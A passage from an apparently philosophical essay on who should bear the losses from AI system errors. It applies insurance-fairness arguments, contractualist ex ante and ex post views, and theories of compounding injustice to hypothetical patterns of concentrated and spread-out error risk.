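| Dollars | Charles | David | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected costs | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
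| Most he would pay for cover | 6,250 | 4,375 | 1,875 |
| Gain at the flat price | 2,000 | 125 | 1,875 |
| Gain at risk-based prices | 1,250 | 875 | 375 |

The total gain is 2,125 dollars either way. Neither man could have produced it alone, so Pantin concludes that neither deserves more of it and that the more equal division is fairer. The reasoning doesn't depend on Charles being to blame for his costs.

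The general version is short. Let *W* be the most a person would pay and *c* the person's expected costs. The flat price cancels out when we compare two people's gains, which leaves:

$$\text{difference at a flat price}=W_C-W_D$$

$$\text{difference at risk-based prices}=(W_C-W_D)-(c_C-c_D)$$

Since Charles has the higher costs, the second figure is lower than the first. Pantin infers that risk-based prices always divide the gains more equally between people who are alike except in their expected loss. This is not always true, because the second figure can fall well below zero. Suppose Charles's costs are almost certain, so insurance removes little uncertainty for him and he would pay only 5,100 dollars for it. David's costs vary widely, and he would pay 4,500. The flat price gives them gains of 850 and 250 dollars, while risk-based prices give them 100 and 1,000. The gap grows from 600 to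 900 dollars, and Charles now gains less than David. Two people with the same dislike of risk can differ in this way. The argument can therefore fail for people with chronic illnesses and predictable costs, who are among those with the most at stake.

Pantin also considers the objection that some insurance is a necessity, and replies that meeting basic needs is the government's job and that it should pay for this with taxes. Pantin argues that making healthy people buy cover at a price they would otherwise refuse removes the consent that markets depend on. Pantin admits that this reply is weaker where legislatures won't act and insurance rules are the only practical way to protect people.

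Luck egalitarians add that Charles didn't choose his genes. But a ban on pricing by unchosen traits can hurt unlucky people as well as help them. Pantin imagines poor families in modest houses beside a fire-prone wilderness, and rich families in inherited mansions safe from fire. If insurers must ignore every unchosen difference, the poor families no longer pay extra for the fire risk, but they also lose the discount for having a cheap house.

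A narrower ban could cover the fire risk and still allow the discount. The legal scholars Kyle Logue and Ronen Avraham argue that such rules can sometimes redistribute money better than taxes do. With a serious genetic disease, for instance, the insurer's actual costs determine the size of the subsidy, so no official has to work out how much each patient should receive. Pantin accepts this argument in particular cases but doesn't think it justifies rejecting risk-based prices in general.

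Charging by risk can also demean people. Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it does this, and a higher premium for a racial minority could be demeaning even if the statistics were accurate. Pantin agrees that such harms may be decisive, and even says that a rigorous application of the egalitarian argument would be "difficult to stomach".

If equal gains matter in insurance, why don't they matter in shops? Two people can pay the same for a cinema ticket, and one can enjoy the film much more. Pantin's answer draws on work by the economists Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein. An insurer's costs depend on who its customers are, so competition pushes each person's price towards their expected loss, which tends to even out the gains. A cinema could even them out only by charging keen customers more, and competitors would undercut it.

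This explains why equal gains are cheap to achieve in insurance, but not why gains are the right thing to equalise. Charles gains so much from the flat price because he would be so badly off without cover. If he pays a risk-based price, he still has 1,500 dollars a year less than David to spend on everything else. Pantin thinks a fair insurance contract should divide its own benefits equally and leave the rest to taxation. Someone who cares how well off Charles and David are overall has little reason to accept that limit, especially if the government never imposes those taxes.

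### Applying the debate to patterns A, B and C

Pantin's measure gives clear results for the running example if we again assume that users would pay 25% more than their expected loss, given what they know.

| | Gain at a flat 10 dollars | Gain at risk-based prices |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A, each user | 2.50 dollars | 2.50 dollars |
| Pattern B, each user with the trait | 240 dollars | 50 dollars |
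| Pattern B, each other user | −10 dollars | 0 |
| Pattern C, each user | 2.50 dollars | nobody can set such prices |

Pattern A leaves little to argue about. Nearly everyone accepts chance solidarity, since there would be no insurance without it.

In pattern B, a flat charge is risk solidarity. People who want to limit the burden on any one person will probably think it worth taking 10 dollars from each low-risk user. People who think everyone should pay only for their own risk would object even to a smaller sum. In pattern C, the same charge benefits every user as far as anyone can tell, so they can all agree to it out of self-interest.

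Better measurement can end that agreement, because once somebody identifies the trait, 95,000 users learn that they have been paying for a risk they don't face. Fröhlich and Williamson observe that people find it easier to take collective responsibility while individual risks are hidden, but add that knowing a person's risk doesn't oblige us to make that person pay for it. Users in pattern C could protect themselves by agreeing to keep the flat charge whatever anyone later discovers. The agreement would have to be binding, because most of them would want to leave once they knew their own risk.

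The same discovery also makes it affordable to help users with the trait. Suppose a person can check an answer and correct any error for 5 dollars. Checking all million requests would cost 5 million dollars, five times the loss it would prevent. Checking only the 50,000 requests from users with the trait would cost 250,000 dollars and prevent the entire loss of 1 million dollars.

Unfortunately, a deployer can use the same knowledge to turn these users away. It then loses only their fees, and its average error rate falls to zero. So a rule that makes deployers search for high-risk groups should also limit what they may do when they find one.

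### Where the analogy with insurance breaks down

A person who buys health or car insurance already has the risk, and the insurer prices it. The risk of an AI error depends partly on a product that somebody else built. The 4% error rate in pattern B applies to these users on this service, and a different service might fail them no more often than anyone else. Amazon's speech recogniser, for example, served African American speakers far better than Google's did. It would be odd to call those speakers high-risk people when their risk changes with the product.

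Fröhlich and Williamson distinguish four kinds of responsibility for a loss: who caused it, who could have controlled it, who is morally responsible for it, and who bears it. Insurance tends to separate these, so a pool can pay an injured member without settling who was at fault. With most AI errors, the developer and deployer caused the loss and had the best chance of preventing it, but the user bears the loss unless somebody intervenes. The developer and deployer may still be free of blame, since even a careful developer can't remove every error.

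Actuarial fairness holds that people should pay for the burden they bring to the pool. It loses most of its appeal here because the 5,000 users brought hardly any of that burden. Charging them 200 dollars each would make them buy protection against a defect in someone else's product.

The argument about incentives still applies, but it now favours charging the deployer. Suppose the deployer could halve the errors by spending 300,000 dollars a year, which would save users 500,000. A deployer that has to pay for the errors will spend the money, and insurance premiums paid by deployers could create a similar incentive. If users bear the losses, the deployer has little reason to act unless many of them leave. The 5,000 users could in theory cover the spending themselves for 60 dollars each a year, but they would first have to find one another.

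Adverse selection still matters where customers have a choice, even if the deployer pays. Suppose the deployer compensates users for every error and adds 10 dollars to everyone's subscription to cover the cost. The 95,000 users without the trait then subsidise the other 5,000, just as they would in a flat-price pool. A rival that refuses people with the trait can offer the same service for 10 dollars less, so making the deployer liable doesn't by itself protect high-risk users from exclusion.

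Many of the people affected never chose the system. Job applicants don't pick the software that screens them, and the people in the British police database didn't ask the police to search their photographs. They can't leave, so adverse selection is no reason to charge them by risk. Pantin's argument is about dividing the gains from a voluntary exchange, so it doesn't fit people who had no choice and may have gained nothing. It fits paying subscribers better, but Pantin compares customers only with one another, so the argument doesn't help decide how much of the loss the deployer should bear.

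*Norris* is a useful precedent for thinking about deployers that blame their suppliers. The ruling is about employers and pensions and doesn't settle any question of AI liability, but its reasoning carries over well. An employer that selects one screening product and makes every applicant use it is in much the same position as Arizona was with its pension companies. It shouldn't escape responsibility by showing that every product on the market had the same fault. What the employer can recover from the developer is a separate matter.

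The case for equal sharing holds up better for AI failures. Unchosen risk is, if anything, a stronger reason here than in insurance, because a company decided how to build and test its product, while nobody gave Charles his disease. The argument from need applies to medical triage and welfare benefits but hardly to photo-search software. The point about group averages is a good reason not to treat a predicted error rate as a fact about a person.

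Still, these were arguments for sharing losses within a pool, and the 95,000 other users didn't cause the errors any more than the 5,000 did. Asking the 95,000 to contribute makes most sense when the deployer can't pay, or when no reasonable effort would have prevented the error. In the second case, AI users are roughly like people who insure against bad luck.

Some users raise their own risk. Suppose a service that reads documents warns a user that blurred scans cause errors, and the user sends one anyway instead of taking another photo. It seems fair for that user to bear part of the loss, for much the same reason that an insurer may charge skydivers more. But this applies only if the user's conduct caused the error, and the user knew it could and could easily have acted differently.

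Fröhlich and Williamson describe a hypothetical case in which liking vampire novels predicts risky behaviour. Readers could choose other books, but that wouldn't make them safer, and the taste might only be a stand-in for a trait such as gender. Informal spelling could also be a stand-in, for a lack of schooling. If an AI system fails these users for a reason other than their spelling, correcting it won't help.

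Sometimes users could avoid the error, but only by doing more than anyone should demand of them. If the trait in pattern B is an old phone, a user might have to spend 600 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 200 dollars a year. A dialect speaker could write every request in standard English, but a company that sells a general-purpose assistant can't reasonably expect people to give up their usual way of writing to get correct answers. A user in severe mental distress may be unable to act on a warning when it matters most.

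Deployers also have an interest in blaming users. In the customer-service study from the previous section, some apparent customer mistakes may have been the agent's failure to understand. A deployer that wants to hold a user responsible should therefore have to show what that user did, not just cite an average for similar people. It should also explain why the product allowed the mistake. Software that can detect a blurred scan, for example, can ask for a sharper one before answering.

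## Judging whether concentrated risk is worse than evenly spread risk

Users lose a total of a million dollars a year in both patterns, but everyone runs the same small risk in pattern A, while 5,000 people run all the risk in pattern B. Whether that makes B worse affects how much effort a deployer owes those 5,000 people and who should bear their losses. To keep discrimination out of the comparison, suppose they are at risk because they own old phones.

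### Adding up the losses

Utilitarians judge an action by the total well-being it produces, whoever enjoys it. If every lost dollar hurts equally, they have no reason to prefer either concentrated or evenly spread losses when the totals are the same, and a deployer that can make only one repair should choose the one that prevents the larger total loss.

But equal dollar losses don't always do equal harm. Someone with 800 dollars in savings can absorb one 500-dollar error, but a second may make them miss the rent. About 18 of the year's 2,000 errors in pattern A hit a user who has already had one that year, compared with about 324 in pattern B. If each of these further errors does twice as much harm as a first one, B is about 15% worse than A.

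The gap widens if the same people stay at risk. Over ten years, three-quarters of the errors in pattern B would hit someone who had already had one, compared with 9% in pattern A. If repeat errors still counted double, B would be about 60% worse. That estimate is probably too high, since most people recover from a 500-dollar loss within a few years, and a user who has had one error may check later answers more carefully. A deployer could improve the estimate by asking users who have had several errors how much the later ones harmed them.

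Repeated errors matter to a utilitarian only because they add to the total harm. Suppose an update to the service in pattern A would cut the year's errors from 2,000 to 1,700, but all the remaining errors would fall on the 5,000 owners of old phones. Even if every error after a person's first counted double, the total harm would fall slightly, so a utilitarian should approve the update. The 5,000 might reasonably object to bearing everyone's losses for such a small gain.

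### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists start from that question. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an action is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and different people's objections can't be added together. You can't reasonably reject a principle that burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. In practice, contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint against each option and favor the option where that complaint is weakest.

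Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. A utilitarian has to work out whether there are enough viewers for their combined upset to outweigh his pain. A contractualist compares Jones with one viewer at a time, and so would save him however many are watching.

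Suikkanen (2019) points out in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that one person's objections add up. A third error affecting the same user therefore strengthens that user's complaint, even if it does no more harm than the first.

The theory is harder to apply to risks. Fried (2015) observes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that no real-world action is certain beforehand to harm anyone, since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire. She argues that people can manage risk only by making the kind of trade-offs between persons that contractualists reject. Contractualists have tried to show otherwise, but they disagree about when to measure a complaint.

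Ex ante contractualists measure a person's complaint by their prospects before the outcome is known, so they multiply the possible loss by its probability. The strongest complaint is then 10 dollars a year in pattern A and 200 in pattern B. Changing from B to A would cost each low-risk user 10 dollars a year and save each high-risk user 190, so B is clearly worse.

Ex post contractualists imagine looking back on the outcome they expect and count the victim's loss in full, however unlikely it was for that person. The worst-hit user will probably have had two errors and lost 1,000 dollars in pattern A, and had four errors and lost 2,000 dollars in pattern B. B is still worse, but its strongest complaint is now twice as large as A's instead of twenty times as large, and the difference arises only because users make repeated requests. If everyone made only one request a year, the worst loss would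 be 500 dollars in both patterns.

### Frick's case for judging by prospects

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes. A virus will kill a million children unless they all get the same vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and an independent 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can name in advance.

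On the ex post view, vaccine 2 is unacceptable because some child will almost certainly die, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick thinks this is a mistake and asks what we would choose for a single child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then vaccine 1 gives Ann 8 and vaccine 2 gives her 9.99:

$$0.999\times10+0.001\times0=9.99$$

Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. If a child died from vaccine 2, one could truthfully tell the parents that it had been the best choice for their child on the evidence available, but nobody could say that about vaccine 3 to the parents of the 1,000.

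Vaccine 2 resembles pattern A, and vaccine 3 resembles pattern B. Suppose the AI service is worth 100 dollars a year to each user before errors. In pattern A, everyone can expect to benefit, because the expected loss is only 10 dollars. In pattern B, the 5,000 can expect to lose 100 dollars more than they gain. Spreading the risk can therefore turn a service that makes some users worse off into one that benefits them all. This seems a better reason to call B worse than the inequality of its risk alone.

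One worry about judging by prospects is that it could justify picking a few people at random for painful medical experiments. Such a rule might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, because each person would probably gain from the research and avoid being chosen. Frick answers with a "decomposition test", which requires each action in a multi-stage policy to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone performs it. Experimenting on an unwilling person fails this test even if the draw was fair.

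The test matters for AI because developers and deployers also make random choices that affect who bears the losses. Suppose a deployer randomly assigns 5,000 users to a cheaper model that gets 4% of their requests wrong, while everyone else gets one that makes no errors. Before the assignment, each user's expected loss is 10 dollars, as in pattern A. Afterward, the losses follow pattern B, and the deployer has to justify that to the 5,000 users. Random choices in training can also determine which people a model fails. Once a developer knows who those people are, it can't defend releasing the model by saying that anyone might have been unlucky.

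### When nobody knows who is at risk

Frick measures prospects by the available evidence. In pattern C, each user has a 5% chance of belonging to the high-risk group, so the strongest complaint is 10 dollars, the same as in pattern A.

Rüger tests this reasoning with a variation on vaccine 3. Doctors have examined all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom the vaccine can't help, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. Frick would have to permit the vaccine in this case but forbid it if the names had survived, even though it would do the same thing to the same children.

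In another of Rüger's cases, which is even less comfortable, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he fires at the one weak box, the person inside dies and the others are unharmed. If he fires at the 25 strong boxes, flying glass permanently disfigures the people inside, which lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if he fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so on the ex ante view you should let one person die. With fewer than 20 people in strong boxes, the same view implies that you should save that person. Rüger thinks this looks like the adding up of small harms that contractualists set out to avoid.

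Frick's view is stricter on deployers than it may seem. In one of Frick's cases, doctors could identify the children with an expensive test. Frick defends going ahead without it because what people must spend on finding out has justifiable limits. That defence fails when the test is cheap. A deployer that already suspects the right trait, and could confirm it for a tiny fraction of the yearly losses, can't claim that everyone's prospects looked equal.

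Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but measures prospects by the real risk instead of the known one. In one case, from Michael Otsuka, a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California. A man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg if it chooses Florida, while choosing California will kill exactly one of 40 million people, the one with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, so each Californian's risk looks like one in 40 million. But that person already exists and is certain to die if the government chooses California, so Steuwer counts their complaint in full, and it outweighs Bob's.

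Now suppose a roulette wheel picks the Californian at random after the decision. Steuwer would then spare Bob's leg, because nobody in California faces more than a one-in-40-million risk. The wheel's victim is only "luckless", not "doomed" like the victim in the genetic case. Many readers will find it hard to save a leg rather than a life in either case, and Steuwer admits that the view still favours identified people over statistical ones. Even if the wheel picked ten people to die, each Californian's risk would be only one in four million, and Bob's complaint would still be stronger.

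On this view, pattern C is as bad as pattern B, because the 5,000 already have the trait and their expected loss is 200 dollars whether or not anyone knows it. The view also explains why their apparent consent counts for little. If the service is worth 100 dollars a year, everyone in pattern C has reason to sign up on the available evidence, but the 5,000 would refuse if they were fully informed.

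Some users can be certain to suffer harm even when the error rate is spread evenly. In the earlier case, every user in pattern A repeats a single question, and about 200 of them get only wrong answers and lose 5,000 dollars each. If their questions are already fixed when the service starts, those 200 have a stronger complaint on Steuwer's view than anyone in pattern B, although the average error rate is the same.

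Steuwer's treatment of pattern C is more convincing than Frick's, because losing a list of names doesn't change what a service does to the people on it. Ignorance still matters when we decide whom to blame. A deployer that searched properly and found nothing has done less wrong than one that knew, even if their users were equally badly off.

### Judging by what happens to people

Ex post contractualism can be applied even when no one knows in advance who will be harmed, but it may forbid too much. Almost any large-scale activity, including aviation and construction, will eventually injure someone badly, and that person's complaint will outweigh the convenience of any single person who benefits.

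The verdict can also depend on how many people one decision covers. Steuwer imagines polluted water that will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. If the state decides for all 40 million residents, a death is likely, and adding the chemical may be impermissible on the ex post view. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance of any death is just over 1%, and adding it may be permissible. In both cases, each resident faces the same choice between losing a finger and taking a tiny risk of death. Similarly, a deployer with ten users in pattern A would expect one error in five years, while one with 100,000 users can be sure of many.

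Suikkanen tries to repair the ex post view by adding a second ground for complaint. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to having been put at risk. If it fires, Smith can object to both the risk and the injury. On this "risk-acknowledging" view, people consider in hindsight both what happened to them and the risks they faced. A user in pattern B who lost 500 dollars has a stronger complaint than one in pattern A who lost the same amount, because the user in pattern B faced a higher risk. The roughly 3,320 people in pattern B who had no errors that year also have a complaint, which a count of victims or an ordinary ex post judgement would miss.

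The view doesn't include a fixed weight for risk. Suikkanen shows that some weight will match almost any set of intuitions about vaccines and similar cases, and presents this as an answer to critics of the ex post view. But without an independent reason to choose a particular weight, we can't use the view to determine how much worse B is than A.

Zameska (2025) raises another complication in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Suppose you must either fire a revolver once at a person, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska argues that an ex post contractualist must destroy the box. We owe justification only to people who exist, and if the box is empty, we can't justify to a real person that we fired at them to protect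 nobody. The argument seems to give the same answer when the box might contain a hundred people. Zameska accepts that this is implausible but traces it to contractualists' general refusal to add up complaints.

The 5,000 in pattern C certainly exist, though we don't know their names, whereas the box may be empty. The box is more like the case of a tester who only suspects that a service fails some hidden group. On Zameska's reasoning, if the stakes are equal, a deployer that must choose between fixing errors for a known group and searching for a group that may not exist should put the known group first.

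### The greater number and the people most at risk

The patterns compared so far all have the same total loss. In practice, helping the people at highest risk may mean preventing fewer losses overall. Epidemiologists know a version of this conflict as Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox," in which a measure for the whole population can prevent more illness than one for people at high risk, yet do very little for any individual. The philosopher Stephen John has examined what contractualists should say about the paradox, and Steuwer counts him among the defenders of the ex ante view.

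Suppose a service leaves 5,000 users with an expected loss of 200 dollars each and the other 95,000 with 10 dollars each, and the deployer can afford only one of two repairs. The first would halve the errors that affect the 5,000, saving each of them 100 dollars, or 500,000 in total. The second would save each of the other users 8 dollars, or 760,000 in total. A utilitarian would choose the second because it saves more overall, while an ex ante contractualist would choose the first because a person denied an expected saving of 100 dollars has a far stronger complaint than a person denied 8.

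A contractualist who never counts how many people have a complaint would have to go much further. Replacing pattern B with a service that costs every user 50 dollars a year would raise the total loss from 1 million to 5 million dollars. The contractualist would still have to favor the change, because each of the 5,000 would have a complaint of 150 dollars against keeping pattern B, and each low-risk user would have a complaint of only 50 dollars against replacing it. Few people would think it right to quintuple the losses for this reason.

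Frick faces the same difficulty when lives are at stake. Suppose a trapped miner will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average. The trapped miner's is an identified life, while those two are statistical lives, because nobody can say whose they will be. On the ex ante view, the trapped miner has the strongest complaint, since none of the others can object to more than a two-percentage-point difference in risk. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, but no individual complaint would be any stronger. Frick concedes that if there were enough other miners, we should let the trapped miner die, and he counts people's overall well-being as a separate consideration. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists can make the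 same exception, so making it gives no reason to prefer Frick's view.

Health services make such choices when they spend money. Frick's chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* discusses an argument by Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, who asked whether there is any moral reason to treat people who already have AIDS when prevention could save more lives. In *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, Bognar argues that governments choosing between deaths and economic harm in an epidemic should not rely on contractualism at all.

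The most disputed point is whether concentration is bad in itself. Steuwer cites a story from the Second World War, told by Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't vouch for it. Airmen at a Pacific base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Their commanders could have sent half of them on one-way flights, carrying extra bombs instead of return fuel, and spared the rest. That would have cut the death rate from 75% to 50%, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that people object to sending anyone to certain death, even when it saves lives overall.

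Nir Eyal suggests that the plan seems wrong because the commanders, not the enemy, would be killing the pilots. Steuwer answers that it would seem just as wrong if saboteurs had drained the fuel from some planes and the commanders only had to decide whether to call them back. Eyal has also defended Churchill's reasoning in a since-debunked story that he let the Germans bomb Coventry to protect secret intelligence and reduce deaths overall.

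If Eyal is right about the pilots, their case gives us no reason to rank pattern B below pattern A, because the deployer's product causes the losses in both. If Steuwer is right, the case still has little bearing on a 4% chance of losing 500 dollars, because that risk dooms nobody. A stronger reason to call B worse is that the 5,000 may be better off without the service. This suggests that a deployer should accept some extra total loss to make the service beneficial for the people at highest risk, but not a fivefold increase to make everyone's risk equal.

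### Compensating people for a risk they had no reason to reject

A practice can be permissible and still injure people. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain what we owe those people. In the paper's example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris from a passing plane hits him in his field. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten of them will be injured. On the ex ante view, air travel is permissible because a one-in-a-million risk is a much smaller burden than giving up flying.

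Suppose that 500,000 dollars would fully make up for Jeb's injury. One scheme pays that sum to each person whom debris injures. Another pays everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Before any accident, both are worth the same to each person at risk:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 500{,}000\text{ dollars}=0.50\text{ dollars}$$

Someone who looks only at prospects and is neutral about risk has no reason to prefer the scheme that would pay Jeb. If the advance payment rises to a dollar, everyone should prefer the advance payment. When Jeb loses his arm, the others can tell him that he has already received his dollar and they owe him nothing more. Endörfer calls this callous and considers four ways of avoiding it.

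- **A duty of aid.** We should help an injured person when it costs us little. If this means only emergency care, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be. If it means the equivalent of 500,000 dollars, it removes his complaint after the event too, so ex post contractualists can also permit air travel. The ex ante view then loses its main advantage, which was that it forbids less.
- **Fear.** A guarantee of payment after an accident would reassure everyone at risk. But the fear of a one-in-a-million accident is slight, and a small addition to the advance payment would make up for it.
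- **Dislike of risk.** Most people would pay something to avoid uncertainty, so they may prefer the guarantee. Again, a larger advance payment would win them over at some point. That might cost more in total, but contractualists don't add up costs across people, and if many share the extra expense, none of them may have a serious complaint.
- **Paying both.** Everyone could get 50 cents in advance, and anyone injured could get 500,000 dollars as well. But people who are neutral about risk would find a dollar in advance just as good, and the original problem returns.

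The answer based on people's dislike of risk depends on how large the advance payment must be. Endörfer mentions 10,000 dollars as a sum people might accept. Paying that to ten million people would cost 100 billion dollars, while compensating the actual victims would cost about 5 million dollars. Payers would notice the difference even if many of them shared the cost. The objection works better if an extra dollar or so is enough, which is plausible for such a tiny risk.

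Ex ante contractualists could also reply with Frick's decomposition test. Refusing to pay Jeb is a separate action, taken when everyone knows who has lost an arm. His burden is now large and certain, while 100 million passengers could compensate all ten victims for 5 cents each. The refusal therefore can't be justified to Jeb, whatever his prospects were earlier. Endörfer could answer, as with aid, that ex post contractualists may permit air travel too if victims are compensated. But this holds only for injuries that money can make good. If the debris kills people, the two views still disagree about whether the flights are permissible.

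A drawback of the reply is that it allows someone who willingly took money in advance to ask for more after losing the bet, which seems wrong when the loss is small and knowingly accepted. A customer who chooses a cheaper plan without refunds has little to complain about after a 500-dollar error. But Jeb never made such a choice, and most job applicants screened by software don't either.

In pattern A, a deployer could take 10 dollars off every subscription and reject all claims. On the ex ante view, this is as good as paying 500 dollars after each error. About 98,000 users would end the year 10 dollars ahead, and about 2,000 would be at least 490 dollars short. In pattern B, the equivalent is a discount of 200 dollars for each of the 5,000. In pattern C, nobody knows which users should get the discount, so the deployer would have to send 200 dollars to everyone, at a cost of 20 million dollars.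 Paying 500 dollars after each error would cost 1 million and reach the right people. So even someone who holds the ex ante view has a practical reason to pay afterwards when the people at risk are unknown, especially if a single deployer has to fund the payments.

Endörfer prefers the ex post view, on which compensation can make a risky practice permissible. Once victims receive enough to make up for their injuries, the strongest complaint belongs to people who would have to give up the practice's benefits. But some treatment remains impermissible because people can reject it whatever the payment. Examples include discrimination and firing a gun with five bullets in six chambers at someone's legs.

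When money can't make up for the harm, as with death, Endörfer would permit a practice that foreseeably kills someone only if forbidding it would lead to more deaths or equally serious harms. For example, ambulances may break traffic rules if doing so kills one person and saves two. A medical triage system could pass this test if it prevented more deaths than it caused, but not if it foreseeably caused deaths only to shorten waiting times.

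The table applies each view to the three patterns. The first two rows give the total harm in a year, and the others give the strongest individual complaint. Suikkanen doesn't discuss compensation, so the entry in the last row follows from counting actual losses in full.

| View | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C | Is compensation owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total counts | 1 million dollars | 1 million dollars | 1 million dollars | Only if paying does more good than it costs |
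| Total, with further errors counting double | equivalent to 1.01 million | equivalent to 1.16 million | equivalent to 1.16 million | As above, with a stronger case for people hit repeatedly |
| Frick's ex ante view | 10 dollars | 200 dollars | 10 dollars, unless the trait is cheap to find | Payment in advance may be enough, unless the decomposition test also covers refusing to pay later |
| Steuwer's ex ante view | 10 dollars | 200 dollars | 200 dollars | As for Frick, but in C only payment after an error can be aimed at the right people |
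| Ex post view | 1,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars | Yes, close to the full loss, after the error |
| Suikkanen's intermediate view | 1,000 dollars, plus a complaint about a low risk | 2,000 dollars, plus a complaint about a high risk | as in B | Yes, for the loss, and perhaps something for the risk |

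## Judging whether it matters which people are affected

Pattern B could take two forms. In one, the 5,000 people at risk speak a minority dialect. In the other, they were born between 1 and 18 March, as about one person in twenty was, and an accident in the training data makes the model mishandle their requests. Everyone in either group faces a 4% error rate and an expected loss of 200 dollars a year. Under theories that measure complaints by risks and losses, the two groups' complaints are equally strong, yet many people would be more troubled by the failures that fall on the dialect speakers.

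Poverty may explain some of this. If dialect speakers are poorer on average, losing 500 dollars hurts them more. But the same loss hurts an equally poor person born in March just as much, so poverty alone doesn't make the dialect matter.

### Exclusion by the same flaw

Someone who can't get a loan because of a March birthday will probably call the decision arbitrary. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that this complaint has little force against a single lender. An algorithm always follows a rule, so "arbitrary" can't mean that the lender had none. If it means "unpredictable", the applicant can object only when the lender announced its criteria and the applicant relied on them. The most plausible meaning is that the rule serves the lender's own aims badly. But then the applicant is objecting that the lender pursues profit inefficiently, and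 the lender has no duty to applicants to be efficient.

Creel and Hellman also consider the principle of treating like cases alike. People are alike only for some purpose, so a rule that treats two equally safe borrowers differently is again just a poor way to find safe borrowers. But refusing someone because of race wrongs the applicant even if race predicts repayment.

But if all lenders use the same rule, or rules learned from the same data, the applicant can't get a loan anywhere. Being shut out of credit or employment greatly limits what a person can do in life, so Creel and Hellman think it needs a justification. There is some justification for a rule that picks good borrowers, though perhaps not enough if the exclusion is severe, and none for a rule based on birthdays. The problem is more serious when more of the sector shares the flaw and when the opportunity is more important, so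 it would hardly arise for photo-search software.

This argument applies to people born in March as much as to dialect speakers, and Creel and Hellman would apply it even to one person whom every system misjudges. Standard group fairness tests do not protect people in this way. Suppose all 2,000 errors fall on people born within the same 18 days of the year. If half of the 100,000 users are women and birthdays are spread evenly, women and men each suffer 1,000 errors in 500,000 requests, a rate of 0.2%. Every large ethnic group also has an error rate of about 0.2%, so the system passes each comparison.

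Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing an algorithm makes systemic exclusion more likely. They worry more that decision-makers who all use one algorithm gather and explore less information than they would with several. Their doubt is easier to accept for hiring than for speech recognition, where commercial products often failed together.

The claim about isolated decisions also has limits. Creel and Hellman discuss areas such as hiring and lending, where decision-makers largely choose their own criteria. A benefits agency, however, must by law pay everyone who qualifies, so even one wrongful refusal denies a claimant money they are entitled to. Similarly, a company that promises every customer no more than one error in 500 requests breaks that promise to people born in March, even if a rival would serve them without error.

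### Earlier wrongs and lasting patterns

*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) gives a reason for concern that could apply to the dialect speakers but not to the other group. Someone compounds an injustice if they add to the harm of an earlier wrong and treat that wrong, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting. Hellman's example is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abuse makes an early death more likely, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more, and the abuse will also cost her money. Hellman counts this as a reason against charging the higher price, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

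Injustice can make data inaccurate, but it can also shape the facts that accurate data records. If managers underrate women, an algorithm that learns from their reviews will underrate women too, and better data would help. But Aliyah, another of Hellman's examples, went to an unfairly underfunded school and lacks the skills that employers want. An employer who turns her down for that reason compounds the injustice, and more accurate data wouldn't change the decision.

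The dialect speakers' errors resemble the managers' reviews more than Aliyah's case. If developers have little text in the dialect because their filters discard it as bad English, the errors may extend an older wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the model just works badly for these speakers, and nobody treats their history as a reason for a decision. The health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores is a clearer case. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that unequal care had kept past spending on these patients low, and the algorithm used that low spending to deny them care again.

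Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose a prison refuses a man early release because he scored badly on a personality test that predicts violence. He would have scored better if he had not been abused as a child. Eidelson thinks the prison owes him what it owes anyone else who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and no more to blame. On this view, Hellman's cases seem wrong partly because they burden people who are already badly off, and partly because profiting from an injustice can look like accepting it. Hellman replied that their intuitions may differ.

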